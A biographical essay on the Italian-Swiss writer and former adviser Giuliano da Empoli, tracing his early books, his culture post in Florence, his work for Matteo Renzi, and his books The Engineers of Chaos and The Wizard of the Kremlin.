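# Giuliano da Empoli: political adviser, essayist and novelist

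## Education, first books and posts in culture and publishing, 1996–2008

Giuliano da Empoli (born 1973) is an Italian and Swiss essayist and novelist who spent the first half of his career as a cultural administrator and political adviser in Italy. He ran cultural policy for the city of Florence, advised Matteo Renzi, prime minister from 2014 to 2016, and founded Volta, a think tank in Milan. He is more widely known for the books he has since written in French, especially *The Wizard of the Kremlin* (2022), a novel about a strategist who works for Vladimir Putin.

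| Years | Posts | Main books |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | Adviser to the minister for institutional reforms (Sept 2000–May 2001); chief content officer, Franco Bernabè and Co (Sept 2001–Apr 2002) | *Un grande futuro dietro di noi* (1996); *La guerra del talento* (2000) |
| 2002–2008 | Director of the Venice Biennale's archive (May 2002–May 2004); chief executive of Marsilio (June 2004–June 2006); adviser to the culture minister (June 2006–Apr 2008); member of the Biennale's board (Dec 2007–Dec 2011) | *Overdose* (2002); *Fuori controllo* (2004); *La sindrome di Meucci* (2006); *Canton Express* (2008); *Obama. La politica nell'era di Facebook* (2008) |
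| 2009–2018 | Assessore for culture, Florence (June 2009–Jan 2012); chairman of the Gabinetto Vieusseux (May 2012–2016); adviser to Renzi at Palazzo Chigi, the prime minister's office; founder of Volta (2016) | *Contro gli specialisti* (2013); *La prova del potere* (2015); *Le Florentin* (2016); *La rabbia e l'algoritmo* (2017) |
| 2019–2026 | Chairman of Volta; professor at Sciences Po in Paris | *The Engineers of Chaos* (2019); *The Wizard of the Kremlin* (2022); *The Hour of the Predator* (2025); *Le Fondateur* (2026) |

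The months in the table come from da Empoli's *Curriculum Vitae* from the Gabinetto Vieusseux, a historic library in Florence. It is his own record of his career and dates from his years as the library's chairman.

English-language biographies call da Empoli "deputy mayor for culture", but his Italian title was *assessore*. An assessore is a member of the *giunta*, the small executive with which an Italian mayor governs, and has charge of one policy area. The mayor appoints the assessori and can dismiss them. "Deputy mayor" is a fair equivalent of the rank but slightly misleading, because Italian cities also have a *vicesindaco*, who stands in when the mayor is away. In Florence in 2009 that was Dario Nardella. Da Empoli remarked that he had not known a person could become an assessore overnight, a line that the columnist Marco Travaglio later quoted against him in the daily *Il Fatto Quotidiano*.

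### Family and education

Da Empoli was born on 27 August 1973 in Neuilly-sur-Seine, a wealthy suburb of Paris. He grew up in several European countries and has spoken French since childhood. The journalist Nicolas Gastineau (2026), in *Giuliano da Empoli, la revanche du Florentin*, describes him as the son and grandson of Italian economists and senior officials, with the calm of people who always have a way out. Gastineau means this partly literally, because da Empoli had two passports and a second literary language, and could leave Italian politics and start again in Paris as a writer.

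On 21 February 1986, when da Empoli was twelve, gunmen on motor scooters shot and wounded his father Antonio, who was in charge of budget and economic planning in Prime Minister Bettino Craxi's office (*Senior Craxi Aide Wounded; Assailant Slain*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). In *Giuliano da Empoli* (2026), the critic Boyd Tonkin attributes the attack to a faction of the Red Brigades and connects it with the role of violence in da Empoli's writing.

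He studied law at La Sapienza in Rome and graduated in 1996 with full marks and honours. According to Travaglio, his supervisor was Sabino Cassese, one of Italy's leading scholars of administrative law. In 2000 da Empoli received a *diplôme d'études approfondies* in political science from Sciences Po in Paris. This was a postgraduate research qualification, since abolished in France, that is usually translated as "master's degree", and da Empoli translates it that way too.

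### *Un grande futuro dietro di noi*

His first book came out in the year he took his law degree. Its title means "a great future behind us", and its subtitle gives the subject as the young and the Italian crisis. Da Empoli treated young Italians as a group with its own interests, held down by its elders and in need of organisation. Gad Lerner introduced him to readers of *La Stampa* on 31 October 1996, under a headline about a child prodigy launching a lobby for the young, an "oppressed class", and telling the over-forties to tremble. *La Repubblica* followed on 25 November with a headline in which the young declared the hunt open.

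Describing the generations as classes was an exaggeration, but the slogans reflected a real economic dispute that a 25-year-old reader in 1996 could understand. In 1995 Lamberto Dini's government had reformed state pensions but kept the old, more generous formula for workers with at least eighteen years of contributions. Much of the cost therefore fell on people who had only just started work or had yet to start.

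Nearly two decades later, Travaglio mocked da Empoli for publishing a book on the problem of youth and then promptly solving his own by becoming a minister's adviser at 23. The remark has some merit as a comment on da Empoli's career, since he attacked a closed establishment that then admitted him almost at once. It does not refute the book, because the case for the young does not depend on whether its author found a job.

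Da Empoli was probably twenty-two when he wrote the book and twenty-three when it came out, though biographies say he published it at twenty-two. He turned twenty-three on 27 August 1996, and both newspaper articles date from that autumn.

The other claim is that *La Stampa* named him "man of the year". The Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a research group in Paris, includes this in its biography of him without a date or reference. Biographies that do give a reference cite Lerner's article, whose headline includes the phrase *enfant prodige* but doesn't mention a man of the year. Late October would also be an odd time to award such a title. Da Empoli doesn't list it in his CV, but he lists no prizes there at all, so the omission proves little. The claim may come from an end-of-year feature that nobody cites, but the evidence biographers have produced shows only that *La Stampa* called him a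 prodigy.

### The essays of 2000–2008

*La guerra del talento* (2000) took up the same grievance by examining meritocracy and mobility in what people then called the new economy. McKinsey consultants had coined the phrase "the war for talent" in 1997 to describe the competition among companies for able staff. The hope in those years was that if firms had to compete for clever people, age and family connections would count for less. That would have been a considerable change in Italy, where da Empoli had just described the young as an oppressed class.

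*Overdose* (2002), whose subtitle translates as "the society of excessive information", is darker in mood. The economist Herbert Simon had set out the basic reasoning behind the idea of overload in 1971. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so abundant information makes attention scarce, and people then compete for it. *La Repubblica* presented the book in April 2002 under a headline about a world overwhelmed by mass narcissism, which might describe a society where everyone competes for attention. Da Empoli was writing about excess before Facebook opened in 2004 and Twitter in 2006, the services that most people now blame for it.

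*Fuori controllo* ("Out of control", 2004) had the widest reach of da Empoli's early books. Its thesis is that Western societies are undergoing "Brazilification". The Canadian novelist Douglas Coupland had already used the word in *Generation X* (1991) for a widening gulf between rich and poor and the disappearance of the middle class, and the German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote in a similar vein about the spread of insecure work to rich countries. Da Empoli gave more weight to how life in such a society feels. He saw hedonism and fear growing side by side, and he thought Europeans could already observe the combination in Brazil. This reverses the usual expectation that poorer countries will catch up with richer ones and come to resemble them.

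An obvious objection to the argument is that it uses "Brazil" as a symbol, which can be made to fit almost any anxious and unequal country. It still found an audience. Beppe Severgnini discussed the idea of a Brazilian future in the *Corriere della Sera* in May 2005, and Tom Hennigan, in *The Irish Times* in July 2007, thought the book "frequently polemical but always thought-provoking". Sulina published it in Brazil, where the magazine *Época* later interviewed da Empoli under a headline presenting the country as the mirror of the world. Grasset published it in Paris. According to Gastineau, Jean-Paul Enthoven, for many years a leading editor at Grasset, discovered da Empoli for France. That connection later proved more important than the sales of the early books suggested.

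*La sindrome di Meucci*, subtitled "against Italian decline", is about Italy's creative industries. Da Empoli dates it to 2006, though some bibliographies give 2005. Antonio Meucci was a Florentine emigrant who built a working voice device in New York before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, but could not afford to maintain his legal claim to it, so the syndrome is inventing things and letting others make the money. *Canton Express* (2008), a historical travel book, pairs a journey to the East that began in 1503 with one in da Empoli's own time. The earlier traveller was Giovanni da Empoli, a Florentine merchant who sailed to India with the Portuguese. The newspaper *Europa* ran its piece on the book under a headline about the younger da Empoli following in his ancestor's footsteps.

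The other book of 2008, *Obama. La politica nell'era di Facebook*, anticipates his later writing most directly. Da Empoli took Barack Obama's rise as an example of autobiographical politics, in which the candidate's life story largely replaces a party programme or an ideology. Obama suited the thesis unusually well because he had published a memoir, *Dreams from My Father*, before he held any elected office, and in the campaign he offered his mixed origins as evidence that the country could be reconciled with itself. Facebook's users were learning to do something similar on a small scale, by presenting their lives to an audience and collecting a following. Chris Hughes, one of the company's founders, had gone to work on Obama's online campaign.

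These essays already contain many of the ideas in da Empoli's later work. The scarcity of attention, fear as a political force and the candidate who reaches voters through a network all return in *The Engineers of Chaos*, where populists benefit from them. Da Empoli's view of who would benefit had changed. In 1996 he spoke for outsiders who wanted to push an older generation aside, and in 2008 his model of the networked politician was a liberal Democrat. By 2025, having belonged to a political elite himself, he was writing with alarm about leaders in politics and technology who, in his words, quoted by Tonkin, had set out to "get rid of the old political elites".

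### Posts in ministries, publishing and the Biennale

While writing these books, da Empoli also contributed columns to the *Corriere della Sera*, *La Repubblica*, *Il Sole 24 Ore* and *Il Riformista*, and presented a weekly talk programme on Radio 24, a financial news station. His main job was advising ministers when the centre-left governed, until 2001 and again from 2006 to 2008. In between, while Silvio Berlusconi was prime minister, he worked mainly in culture and business.

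It is a little uncertain when da Empoli began advising ministers. Travaglio writes that he advised Antonio Maccanico, the communications minister, from the age of 23, and then served in the prime minister's department from 1999 to 2001. The CV from the Gabinetto Vieusseux lists nothing before September 2000, when da Empoli became adviser to the minister for institutional reforms, a post within the prime minister's department that he held until May 2001. That minister was again Maccanico, so the two accounts may well describe one long association of which da Empoli lists only the final months. The CV is the safer guide to dates, because Travaglio is hostile and careless with figures (he gives da Empoli's age as 39 when Renzi was already prime minister and da Empoli was at least 40). But the CV does not settle whether he held the earlier job, since people often leave junior posts off their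 CVs.

After the centre-left lost the election of May 2001, da Empoli spent eight months as chief content officer of Franco Bernabè and Co. Bernabè, a former head of the energy company Eni and of Telecom Italia, also became president of the Venice Biennale, which runs the city's international art and architecture exhibitions and its film festival. Short biographies leave out da Empoli's job at Bernabè's company, but it helps explain his next one. In May 2002 he went straight from the company to the Biennale, where he directed the Historical Archive of Contemporary Arts for two years. The archive keeps the papers, photographs, films and books that document the Biennale's activities since its first exhibition in 1895.

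In June 2004, at thirty, he became chief executive (*amministratore delegato*) of Marsilio, the Venetian publishing house that had brought out all his previous books. He stayed until June 2006.

Da Empoli left to become an adviser to Francesco Rutelli, a former mayor of Rome who became deputy prime minister and minister of culture when Romano Prodi returned to power in May 2006. His best-documented work at the ministry is the Italian Design Council, set up in Milan in 2007, which biographies credit to him. Readers of *La sindrome di Meucci* might have expected him to want such a body, since Italians have plenty of design ideas and a strong interest in earning money from them. His post ended in April 2008, the month Berlusconi won the election that followed the fall of Prodi's government.

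In December 2007, while still working for Rutelli, da Empoli joined the board of directors of the Biennale, where he had earlier run a department. The board has general oversight of the institution, and the culture ministry supervises it, so for four months he both advised the minister and helped govern a body the minister supervised. His board seat, unlike his ministry job, did not depend on who won the election. He kept it until December 2011, through most of his time as assessore in Florence.

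## Working with Matteo Renzi in Florence and Rome, 2009–2018

Matteo Renzi was 34 when he became mayor of Florence in June 2009 and brought da Empoli into his city cabinet. He had spent the previous five years running the province of Florence. His party, the Democratic Party, had been formed less than two years earlier, when former Communists merged with mostly Catholic centrists. Renzi came from the centrists, and the wing that formed around him wanted the party to be more moderate and friendlier to markets. From 2010 he called for the *rottamazione*, or scrapping, of the party's older leaders, using the Italian word for scrapping a car. He won the party leadership in December 2013 and served as prime minister from February 2014 to December 2016.

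Da Empoli had told young Italians in 1996 to stop deferring to their elders. Renzi, about a year and a half younger, used the same grievance to win office. In the Comune di Firenze's five-year programme, *Documento programmatico 2009/2014* (2009), the new administration spoke for a generation that others had sometimes derided and often criticised, and that would take risks instead of waiting its turn.

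### The culture post in Florence

Da Empoli's full title was assessore for culture "and contemporaneity". From June 2009 to January 2012 he was responsible for the city's own museums and libraries, its summer programme and its grants to cultural associations. He did not control the museums that most tourists come for, the Uffizi and the Accademia (where Michelangelo's *David* stands), because they belong to the state.

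He began with a BarCamp, a conference where the participants propose the sessions, in the town hall, Palazzo Vecchio, on 11 July 2009. One woman there said that "Florence is the next Florence", and he made this the title of his strategy. The Comune di Firenze's paper, *Florence is the next Florence*, went online for a month of public comments. In October the administration made it part of the official programme and referred readers to it for cultural policy.

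Da Empoli thought Florence was living off its inheritance. He offered three recent signs of decline: tourist numbers were falling faster than in other Italian art cities, Gucci had moved its headquarters to Rome, and many young people said in a survey that they planned to leave a city they found unwelcoming. He admitted that none of these directly concerned culture but argued that all had a cultural cause. That is plausible for the young people but much less so for Gucci, since companies move their headquarters for many reasons.

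Da Empoli argued that Florence should decide on contents first, then use closed cinemas and disused factories to house them. Other cities had copied Bilbao, where the Guggenheim opened a spectacular museum in 1997, by commissioning a building first and deciding later what to put in it. His cautionary example was a museum in Sheffield that closed after fifteen months, having drawn less than a quarter of the expected visitors. He also believed that an assessore for culture could do little alone. Zurich owed its revival to simpler licensing and freer opening hours, which had made room for hundreds of galleries, cafés and restaurants, so in his view the mayor and the whole giunta made cultural policy, even if unintentionally.

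The Florence art blog arttrav discussed da Empoli's worry that visitors never came back. The blogger thought plenty was already going on in the city but had barely noticed it in ten years of living there, which would make publicity as much of a problem as supply. Da Empoli conceded at the end of the paper that readers expecting a plan arranged by budget headings might be disappointed.

On 29 June 2010, his department reported on its first year, in the Comune di Firenze's *Prima relazione annuale* (2010). The department described ten projects and admitted three setbacks, but gave almost no spending figures, so readers could not judge whether the city had spent its money well, though they could check some of the promises.

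| Announced in 2009 | What followed |
|---|---|
| An online call for summer events by November 2009 | The call opened in the autumn, and the department chose 17 projects for summer 2010 |
| A new kind of art-house cinema at the Alfieri from early 2010 | Asbestos in the building delayed the work |
| A daily public talk by a visitor to the city from early 2010 | The department moved the start to early 2011 |
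| The return of the Forte Belvedere, a Medici fortress, to cultural use | The fortress was still under judicial seizure in June 2010 |
| A joint card for non-state museums, open to state museums | Renzi and the culture minister agreed on a Firenze Card in January 2011 |

Da Empoli had also wanted to give cultural associations three-year agreements so that they could plan ahead, but the city's finances were too uncertain, and the national government announced further cuts that June.

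Some of the successes in the report had begun before him. Attendance at the Palazzo Strozzi exhibition centre rose by 24 per cent, but he had already named it in his 2009 paper as the one place in Florence where time had not stopped. Visits to the Oblate library had already grown from about 50,000 in 2006 to more than 360,000 in 2008. His own contribution there was smaller and easier to verify. The library now stayed open until midnight from Tuesday to Saturday, and a third of all loans and returns took place in the evening. The department itself described the year's main new initiatives, including the night festival and the commission for public art, as solutions that other cities had already tried.

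Florence was turning Le Murate, a former convent and prison, into a centre for contemporary culture. Besides workshops and a literary café, da Empoli's department planned a residence there for "smart dissidents", people who used the internet to defend freedom of information under authoritarian governments. They could stay for one to six months. The residence was still being designed in June 2010. Da Empoli was hopeful about the internet at the time, but later described it mainly as a tool for populists.

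The Notte Bianca, or "white night", filled the city's streets, museums and libraries with events until dawn. For the 2011 edition, on the night of 30 April, the news site Blitz Quotidiano counted more than 100 events in 60 places and nearly 9,000 museum admissions. Renzi put the crowd at over 100,000. The prefect banned the sale of takeaway alcohol that night, and Blitz Quotidiano (2011) reported that the authorities brought charges against the owners of six premises, two of whom also faced fines of €5,000 for serving alcohol without a licence.

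### The agreement with the ministry, and the critics

The Firenze Card depended on the state, because a museum pass without the state-run Uffizi would have had little appeal. On 13 January 2011 Renzi and the culture minister, Sandro Bondi, signed the Comune di Firenze's *Protocollo di intesa per la definizione e finalizzazione di azioni condivise* (2011), agreeing to start the card at once. The agreement does not mention da Empoli, though he had proposed a joint card in 2009.

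The city also stood to gain something more valuable, between 15 and 20 per cent of the ticket income of Florence's state museums. The money would go towards improving the city and its residents' access to its heritage, and the city would propose how to use it. But Bondi and Renzi made an exception for 2011 to 2013, when the entire share would go to the Grandi Uffizi, the state's project to enlarge the gallery. Da Empoli left in January 2012, so none of this income could have reached his department while he ran it.

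In August 2010 Renzi claimed that the *David* belonged to the city. He did not get the statue, but he seems to have exchanged the claim for a share of the ticket income, which appears in the agreement's article on the *David*. He then had to wait three years for the money. *Art according to Matteo Renzi*, a hostile survey of his years as mayor by the art magazine Finestre sull'Arte, was slightly unfair in dismissing the claim as a stunt that ended in nothing.

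The same magazine listed the search for a lost Leonardo first among Renzi's "gimmicks". The city had signed an agreement in Washington with National Geographic to look for the *Battle of Anghiari*, a mural that some scholars believe survives behind Giorgio Vasari's frescoes in Palazzo Vecchio. Da Empoli's department counted this among its achievements and expected it to draw the world's art historians to the building. Finestre sull'Arte acknowledged that the idea predated Renzi. The search never found the mural.

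Renzi's political opponents also concentrated on him. In mid-2011 Blitz Quotidiano reported the end-of-year marks that the centre-right group on the city council had given the giunta. Giovanni Galli, a former goalkeeper who had lost the 2009 election to Renzi, led the group. Everyone failed, and Renzi got four out of ten. The councillors complained of "two years of slogans and promises not kept", chiefly over transport, infrastructure and security, and said that Renzi had done more for his national image than for Florence. They did not single out culture, but the administration had invited the criticism about image by advertising itself with a treasure hunt and an all-night party.

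Residents of Piazza Santa Croce had a more specific complaint, about noise. The square was the showpiece of the city's summers, hosting Patti Smith in 2009 and Leonard Cohen in 2010. In November 2011 a court ruled in the residents' favour, finding that some events there had exceeded even the raised noise limits the city had authorised. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the judges accepted that the city could use the square as it saw fit, provided it did not harm people's health. Da Empoli replied that the city would obey the ruling and appeal against it. The dispute exposed a difficulty in his plan to revive Florence at night, since noise could disturb the sleep of many residents he wanted to keep in the centre.

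The Maggio Musicale, the city's opera foundation, fared worse. In its 2010 report, da Empoli's department had presented the foundation's new superintendent, a 37-year-old engineer, as proof that people could run things in Florence without fifty years of experience. By early 2013 a government-appointed commissioner had replaced her, after auditors found a €14.5 million shortfall in the accounts. Blitz Quotidiano traced the losses to 2009, before her appointment, and noted that Renzi chaired the foundation and had strongly backed her. Da Empoli had been gone for a year by then, but the case is a good reason not to judge those years by the department's own report.

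### Big Bang and the Gabinetto Vieusseux

Da Empoli left the giunta about halfway through its term. The Florentine, the city's English-language newspaper, reported that Renzi would take over culture himself and that da Empoli would spend a sabbatical in the United States, then return to manage a think tank called Big Bang.

Big Bang was originally the name of a convention that Renzi's supporters held in October 2011 at the Leopolda, a disused railway station in Florence. Renzi had considered turning it into a think tank but rejected the idea on stage. "What's the use of it?" he asked, according to Blitz Quotidiano, and he sent his audience to discuss a hundred proposals online instead. Within about three months he had evidently changed his mind. A Big Bang foundation was set up in 2012 and took the name Open the following year, but it is known mainly for raising money for Renzi's conventions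 and campaigns. Da Empoli's Gabinetto Vieusseux CV lists no job there, and the next post it gives after the giunta is the library's chairmanship, from May 2012. The sabbatical can therefore have lasted only a few months, and the think tank post may never have materialised.

Why he left is unclear. In the second part of Gastineau's *Giuliano da Empoli, la revanche du Florentin* (2026), several people close to the two men describe their relationship as a "thwarted love story". The description would fit an early exit followed by a return, but it is weak evidence of a quarrel.

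As chair of the Gabinetto Vieusseux until 2016, da Empoli held a respected position in Florence outside the giunta. Giovan Pietro Vieusseux, a merchant from a Swiss family, founded the institute in 1819 as a reading room where subscribers could find the foreign press. Da Empoli had cited its founding in his 2009 strategy as an example of what Florence owed to foreigners.

He also returned to writing. *Contro gli specialisti* ("Against the specialists", 2013), whose subtitle refers to the revenge of humanism, took up an idea from his time in office. In his strategy paper, he had called for Florence to welcome "new humanists", people who work across the arts and sciences. His department had planned a festival for them in May 2011, with Steve Jobs as one of its models.

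### Adviser at Palazzo Chigi

When Renzi became prime minister in February 2014, da Empoli followed him to Palazzo Chigi. The best account of his work there comes from Filippo Sensi, Renzi's spokesman and now a senator, who spoke to Gastineau. Da Empoli travelled with Renzi to the main international meetings, including one with Barack Obama at the White House. Sensi recalls that da Empoli liked to be "the third person in the room", who said nothing and noticed details that the politician could not see. He had no dealings with the public and wrote no speeches. English-language biographies often call him a "senior adviser", which suggests a larger part in deciding policy than Sensi describes.

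Sensi's account rules out the idea that da Empoli wrote Renzi's lines or ran his communications. Sensi was the spin doctor, and Italians compared him with Tony Blair's press chief, Alastair Campbell. He saw da Empoli at work and seems fond of him, so there is little reason to think he was belittling a rival. But an adviser who keeps quiet in a meeting may say a great deal to his boss in private, and a spokesman would not necessarily hear it.

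Da Empoli's formal position under Renzi is also unclear. SIAF, a Zurich institute that organises public lectures, dates the job to 2014–2016 in its 2026 speaker biography. His Gabinetto Vieusseux CV includes a book from 2015 but no post in Renzi's government, although it dates his earlier jobs with ministers to the month. He may have updated only the list of books, or he may have advised Renzi without a regular appointment. At the same time he was writing columns for the Rome daily *Il Messaggero* and two magazines, which would be unusual for a full-time official.

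He did address the public through books about the government he served. *La prova del potere* ("The test of power", 2015) has a subtitle about a new generation at the helm of a very old country, which applies the theme of his first book to government. *Le Florentin* (2016), published by Grasset in Paris, introduced French readers to Renzi's "art of governing". A serving adviser can observe a prime minister closely but is not well placed to criticise him, so both books are better evidence of how da Empoli wanted people to see Renzi than of his own influence. They do qualify Sensi's picture of a silent man, because da Empoli left the speeches to others but argued for Renzi in books in two languages.

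Giovanni Orsina, a political historian at Luiss, a private university in Rome, takes a less flattering view of Renzi. He told Gastineau that Renzi was "hyperkinetic" and tried to outrun the populists by acting first and borrowing some of their rhetoric. Orsina thought Renzi was in many ways a populist himself. Speed later became a central theme in da Empoli's writing about very different politicians.

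### Volta, the referendum and the Senate

In 2016 da Empoli founded Volta, a think tank with offices in Milan, Rome and Brussels. Its stated aim, according to a speaker page for the Progressive Governance conference of June 2020, is to create and spread "the big ideas needed to reenergise the public debate". Gastineau calls it the ideological organ of Renzi's brief period in power.

Volta belonged to Global Progress, an international network of centre-left politicians and advisers led by John Podesta, who had been Bill Clinton's chief of staff and later advised Obama. Its members continued the tradition of Blair's "third way". According to Gastineau, they wanted to make the left more moderate, more open to markets and readier to deregulate. The network suited da Empoli, who had specialised in foreign meetings as an adviser.

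Volta's output is harder to establish than its connections. The conference and SIAF do not credit it with any particular study or policy, and da Empoli's books have attracted far more attention. He was still its chairman in 2020. According to SIAF's biography, he founded Volta "since 2016", which suggests that he still has a role there but does not confirm that he runs it.

The network's American connections mattered in 2016, when Renzi held a referendum on constitutional reform. Italy's two parliamentary chambers had equal powers, and a government needed the confidence of both. Renzi proposed to cut the Senate from 315 elected members to 100, nearly all of them regional councillors and mayors, and to end its power to bring down governments. Supporters expected faster legislation, while opponents feared that the prime minister would gain too much power. Jim Messina, who had managed Obama's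 2012 campaign and was famous for using data to target voters, came to Rome to advise the Yes side.

Renzi had said he would resign if he lost the referendum, which gave anyone who disliked him a reason to vote No, whatever they thought of the Senate. In 2008 da Empoli had admired the way Obama made his own life the message of his campaign. In the referendum, the same method worked against Renzi, who had lost his popularity. On 4 December 2016 about 59 per cent voted No, though Tuscany was one of only three regions where Yes won. Renzi resigned, which also ended da Empoli's time at Palazzo Chigi.

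Da Empoli then stood for the Senate in Tuscany in the general election of March 2018 and lost, according to Gastineau. If the reform had passed, voters would no longer have elected senators directly, and he would have had no seat to contest. Under the electoral law of 2017, just over a third of the seats went to the winners of local contests and most of the others to closed party lists, on which a candidate's chances depended largely on his place. Gastineau gives neither the constituency nor the votes, so it is unclear whether Tuscan voters rejected da Empoli personally or his party won too few seats to reach him on its list. The Democratic Party took only about 19 per cent of the vote nationally, although Renzi won a Senate seat in Florence.

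Da Empoli stood for the Senate fifteen months after the referendum, when Renzi's side was already in retreat, and gave up Italian politics only after losing an election himself. That record counts against an Italian political adviser's remark to Gastineau that he was "not the kind of man to stay during defeats".

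## The Engineers of Chaos and The Wizard of the Kremlin

Da Empoli settled permanently in Paris in 2019, the year after he lost the Senate race. *Europe's New Court Intellectual* (2026), a critical essay in the American journal *Liberties*, quotes him as saying that the city's "intimate connection between literature and politics" drew him there. He also had practical reasons, since Grasset had already published him in France and Renzi no longer had a government to advise.

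He also returned to Sciences Po to teach. SIAF dates the job to 2021, before the novel that made him famous, so he probably got it because of his essays and his years in government. A New York Times report of January 2023, which Jordan News reprinted as *A hit French novel tries to explain Putin*, confirms that he was teaching there by then. His subject and rank are less certain. Loris Casadei (2025), in the magazine *Venezia News*, calls him a professor of comparative politics, but Sciences Po employs many practitioners who teach a course alongside other work, and English and Italian writers tend to call all of them professors. The university's invitation to a debate he chaired in January 2026, on the Sciences Po Alumni page *Les Grandes Conférences* (2026), describes him only as an "essayist and former political adviser".

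### The argument of *The Engineers of Chaos*

*Les Ingénieurs du chaos*, which JC Lattès published in 2019, is about the strategists who work for populists. They include Dominic Cummings, who directed the official campaign for Brexit, and Arthur Finkelstein, an American pollster who advised Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Da Empoli wanted to explain how people with incompatible demands come to vote the same way.

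His argument starts with anger. Following the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, he thinks of the churches and the revolutionary left as banks where people once deposited their anger, trusting the institution to invest it in a future reckoning. Those banks have mostly closed, but people are still angry. Social media companies earn their money by holding attention, and a post that makes people furious tends to hold it better than a reasonable one. The companies therefore spread anger, whatever its target, and collect data on what provokes each user.

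A strategist can use that data to send each group of voters a message that the others never see. A party that campaigns on television sends everyone the same message, so it needs one that most people can accept, which pulls it towards the centre. Online, the party can look for the groups with the strongest grievances, however small or eccentric, inflame each one separately and add up the votes. The groups need not agree, or even know about each other, so the party can win a majority from the extremes without a consistent programme.

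Da Empoli's clearest illustration is Brexit. The Leave campaign could warn animal lovers about European rules that harmed animals, and hunters about European rules that protected them. It could complain about Brussels bureaucracy to people who wanted a smaller state, and tell supporters of the welfare state that the EU was taking money from it. All of them would then vote Leave. Tonkin is referring to this when he identifies anger with "quite contradictory targets" as the key to such victories in da Empoli's account.

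In 2018 Facebook gave a parliamentary committee copies of adverts by Vote Leave, the campaign Cummings directed, and they partly support da Empoli's account. Some attacked the EU over bullfighting or polar bears, others over Turkey's possible membership and a supposed threat to British kettles. But the adverts are better evidence that the campaign's messages varied than that they contradicted each other, and they can't show how many people changed their minds. Leave won by nearly 1.3 million votes after decades of hostile newspaper coverage of the EU, most of it published before Facebook existed.

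Da Empoli had also seen firsthand that data targeting is not enough, when Jim Messina's skill at it did not save Renzi's referendum. By da Empoli's reasoning, the Yes campaign lacked anger, which a sitting prime minister was badly placed to stir up.

### The case of the Five Star Movement

He had put both ingredients in the title of an earlier Italian book, *La rabbia e l'algoritmo* ("Anger and the algorithm", 2017). The book was about the Five Star Movement, which had campaigned against Renzi's reform, and in the subtitle he promised to take the movement seriously. Two years later the movement was one of the main cases in *The Engineers of Chaos*.

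The anger came from Beppe Grillo, a comedian whose shows attacked politicians and big companies. Gianroberto Casaleggio, a web consultant, persuaded him to start a blog in 2005. Casaleggio's company ran the blog and could see from its traffic and comments which subjects roused readers, then return to those and drop the others. Readers began to meet in local groups. In September 2007 they filled squares across Italy for a "V-Day", named after an obscenity, and signed a petition to keep convicted criminals out of parliament. Grillo and Casaleggio founded the movement in 2009. Its members chose candidates and policies by voting online, on a system that Casaleggio's company controlled.

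In da Empoli's view this was a new kind of party, which promoted whichever policies attracted most interest, much as a search engine ranks web pages. It had little doctrine, so environmentalists could join alongside people who distrusted vaccines or resented politicians' salaries. In the election of March 2018 it won almost 33 per cent of the vote and became the largest party in parliament.

He may have exaggerated how far the founders controlled it. In January 2014 members voted online to abolish the crime of illegal immigration, three months after Grillo and Casaleggio warned that such a policy would have ruined the movement at the polls. If the two men had used the system only to steer their followers, they would hardly have allowed that result.

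Events after the book came out supported his view of the movement's doctrine. After governing with the hard-right League, the movement formed a government in September 2019 with the Democratic Party, which it had insulted for a decade. But by 2022 its vote had fallen to about 15 per cent. A party in opposition can win votes from people with contradictory grievances, but once in office it has to disappoint some of them.

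### A night with Vadim Baranov

While researching these strategists, da Empoli became interested in Vladislav Surkov, for many years Vladimir Putin's chief ideologist. He began a novel about him during the Covid lockdown. In *La magie (noire) du Kremlin* (2022), an interview with the editor of the Russian-language Swiss newspaper Nasha Gazeta, the two agreed that the novel could count as a spin-off of *The Engineers of Chaos*. When she asked whether Surkov or Putin was the chief engineer, da Empoli said it was Putin.

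The narrator of *The Wizard of the Kremlin* is an unnamed scholar from Paris who is in Moscow to study Yevgeny Zamyatin. Zamyatin's novel *We*, written in the early 1920s, describes a state that regulates every hour of its citizens' lives and houses them behind glass. One night the narrator sees a line from *We* on a social media account under the name Nicolas Brandeis, and he replies with the next sentence. Brandeis was once the pen name of Vadim Baranov, who advised Putin, "the Tsar", for fifteen years before disappearing from public life. The narrator assumes he is writing to a student in Kazan. Soon afterwards a black Mercedes takes him to a house in the forest, where Baranov shows him the original of Zamyatin's 1931 letter asking Stalin for permission to leave the country. Baranov tells his own story from the third chapter on.

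The letter is typical of how da Empoli mixes fact and invention. Zamyatin did write to Stalin that year, and did leave, but da Empoli invented Baranov's ownership of the original. In a note at the front of *Le mage du Kremlin*, da Empoli (2022) explains that he has given real people private lives and imaginary words, but that this is still "a true Russian story". Baranov is also part real and part invented.

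| Baranov | Surkov |
|---|---|
| Directs plays, then produces reality television | Studied theatre directing, then worked in public relations for Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank and for a television channel |
| Publishes essays, stories and a play as Nicolas Brandeis | Is widely believed to have written the novel *Close to Zero* (2009) as Natan Dubovitsky |
| Resigns after fifteen years with the Tsar | Joined the Kremlin staff in 1999 and left for good in 2020 |
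| Inherits a library from an aristocratic grandfather | Had a Chechen father and spent his early childhood in Chechnya |
| Loses the woman he lives with to Khodorkovsky | No known equivalent |

The novel's largest invention is its change to the adviser's family. Putin's rise began with the second Chechen war, an important part of the novel, and a half-Chechen adviser would have had a much stranger view of the war than the grandson of a Russian nobleman.

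Da Empoli keeps the public events and invents the conversations behind them. In the first chapter, Russians wake up to learn that the police have arrested the country's richest businessman, or that Putin will now appoint the heads of the regions himself. These events happened in 2003 and 2004, but in the novel each follows a late-night talk between Putin and Baranov. Yevgeny Prigozhin, later famous for his Wagner mercenaries, founded a troll farm in real life, and in the novel he sets it up with Baranov.

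Baranov believes that power depends on feelings and that a ruler's job is to manage them. "Politics has only one purpose: to respond to the terrors of man," he says in a passage that Casadei quotes, and he thinks anger is permanent and a ruler can only direct it. Russians were afraid after the disorder of the 1990s, so the Tsar offered them a strong state, and war when it helped. Baranov sees the fighting in eastern Ukraine the same way. In a passage reproduced in *Russia as the West's nightmare machine* (2022), he tells a fighter there that the war "is not fought in reality" but "in people's minds". It is meant to convince Ukrainians that their revolution brought them only anarchy, and to make Westerners fear Russia again.

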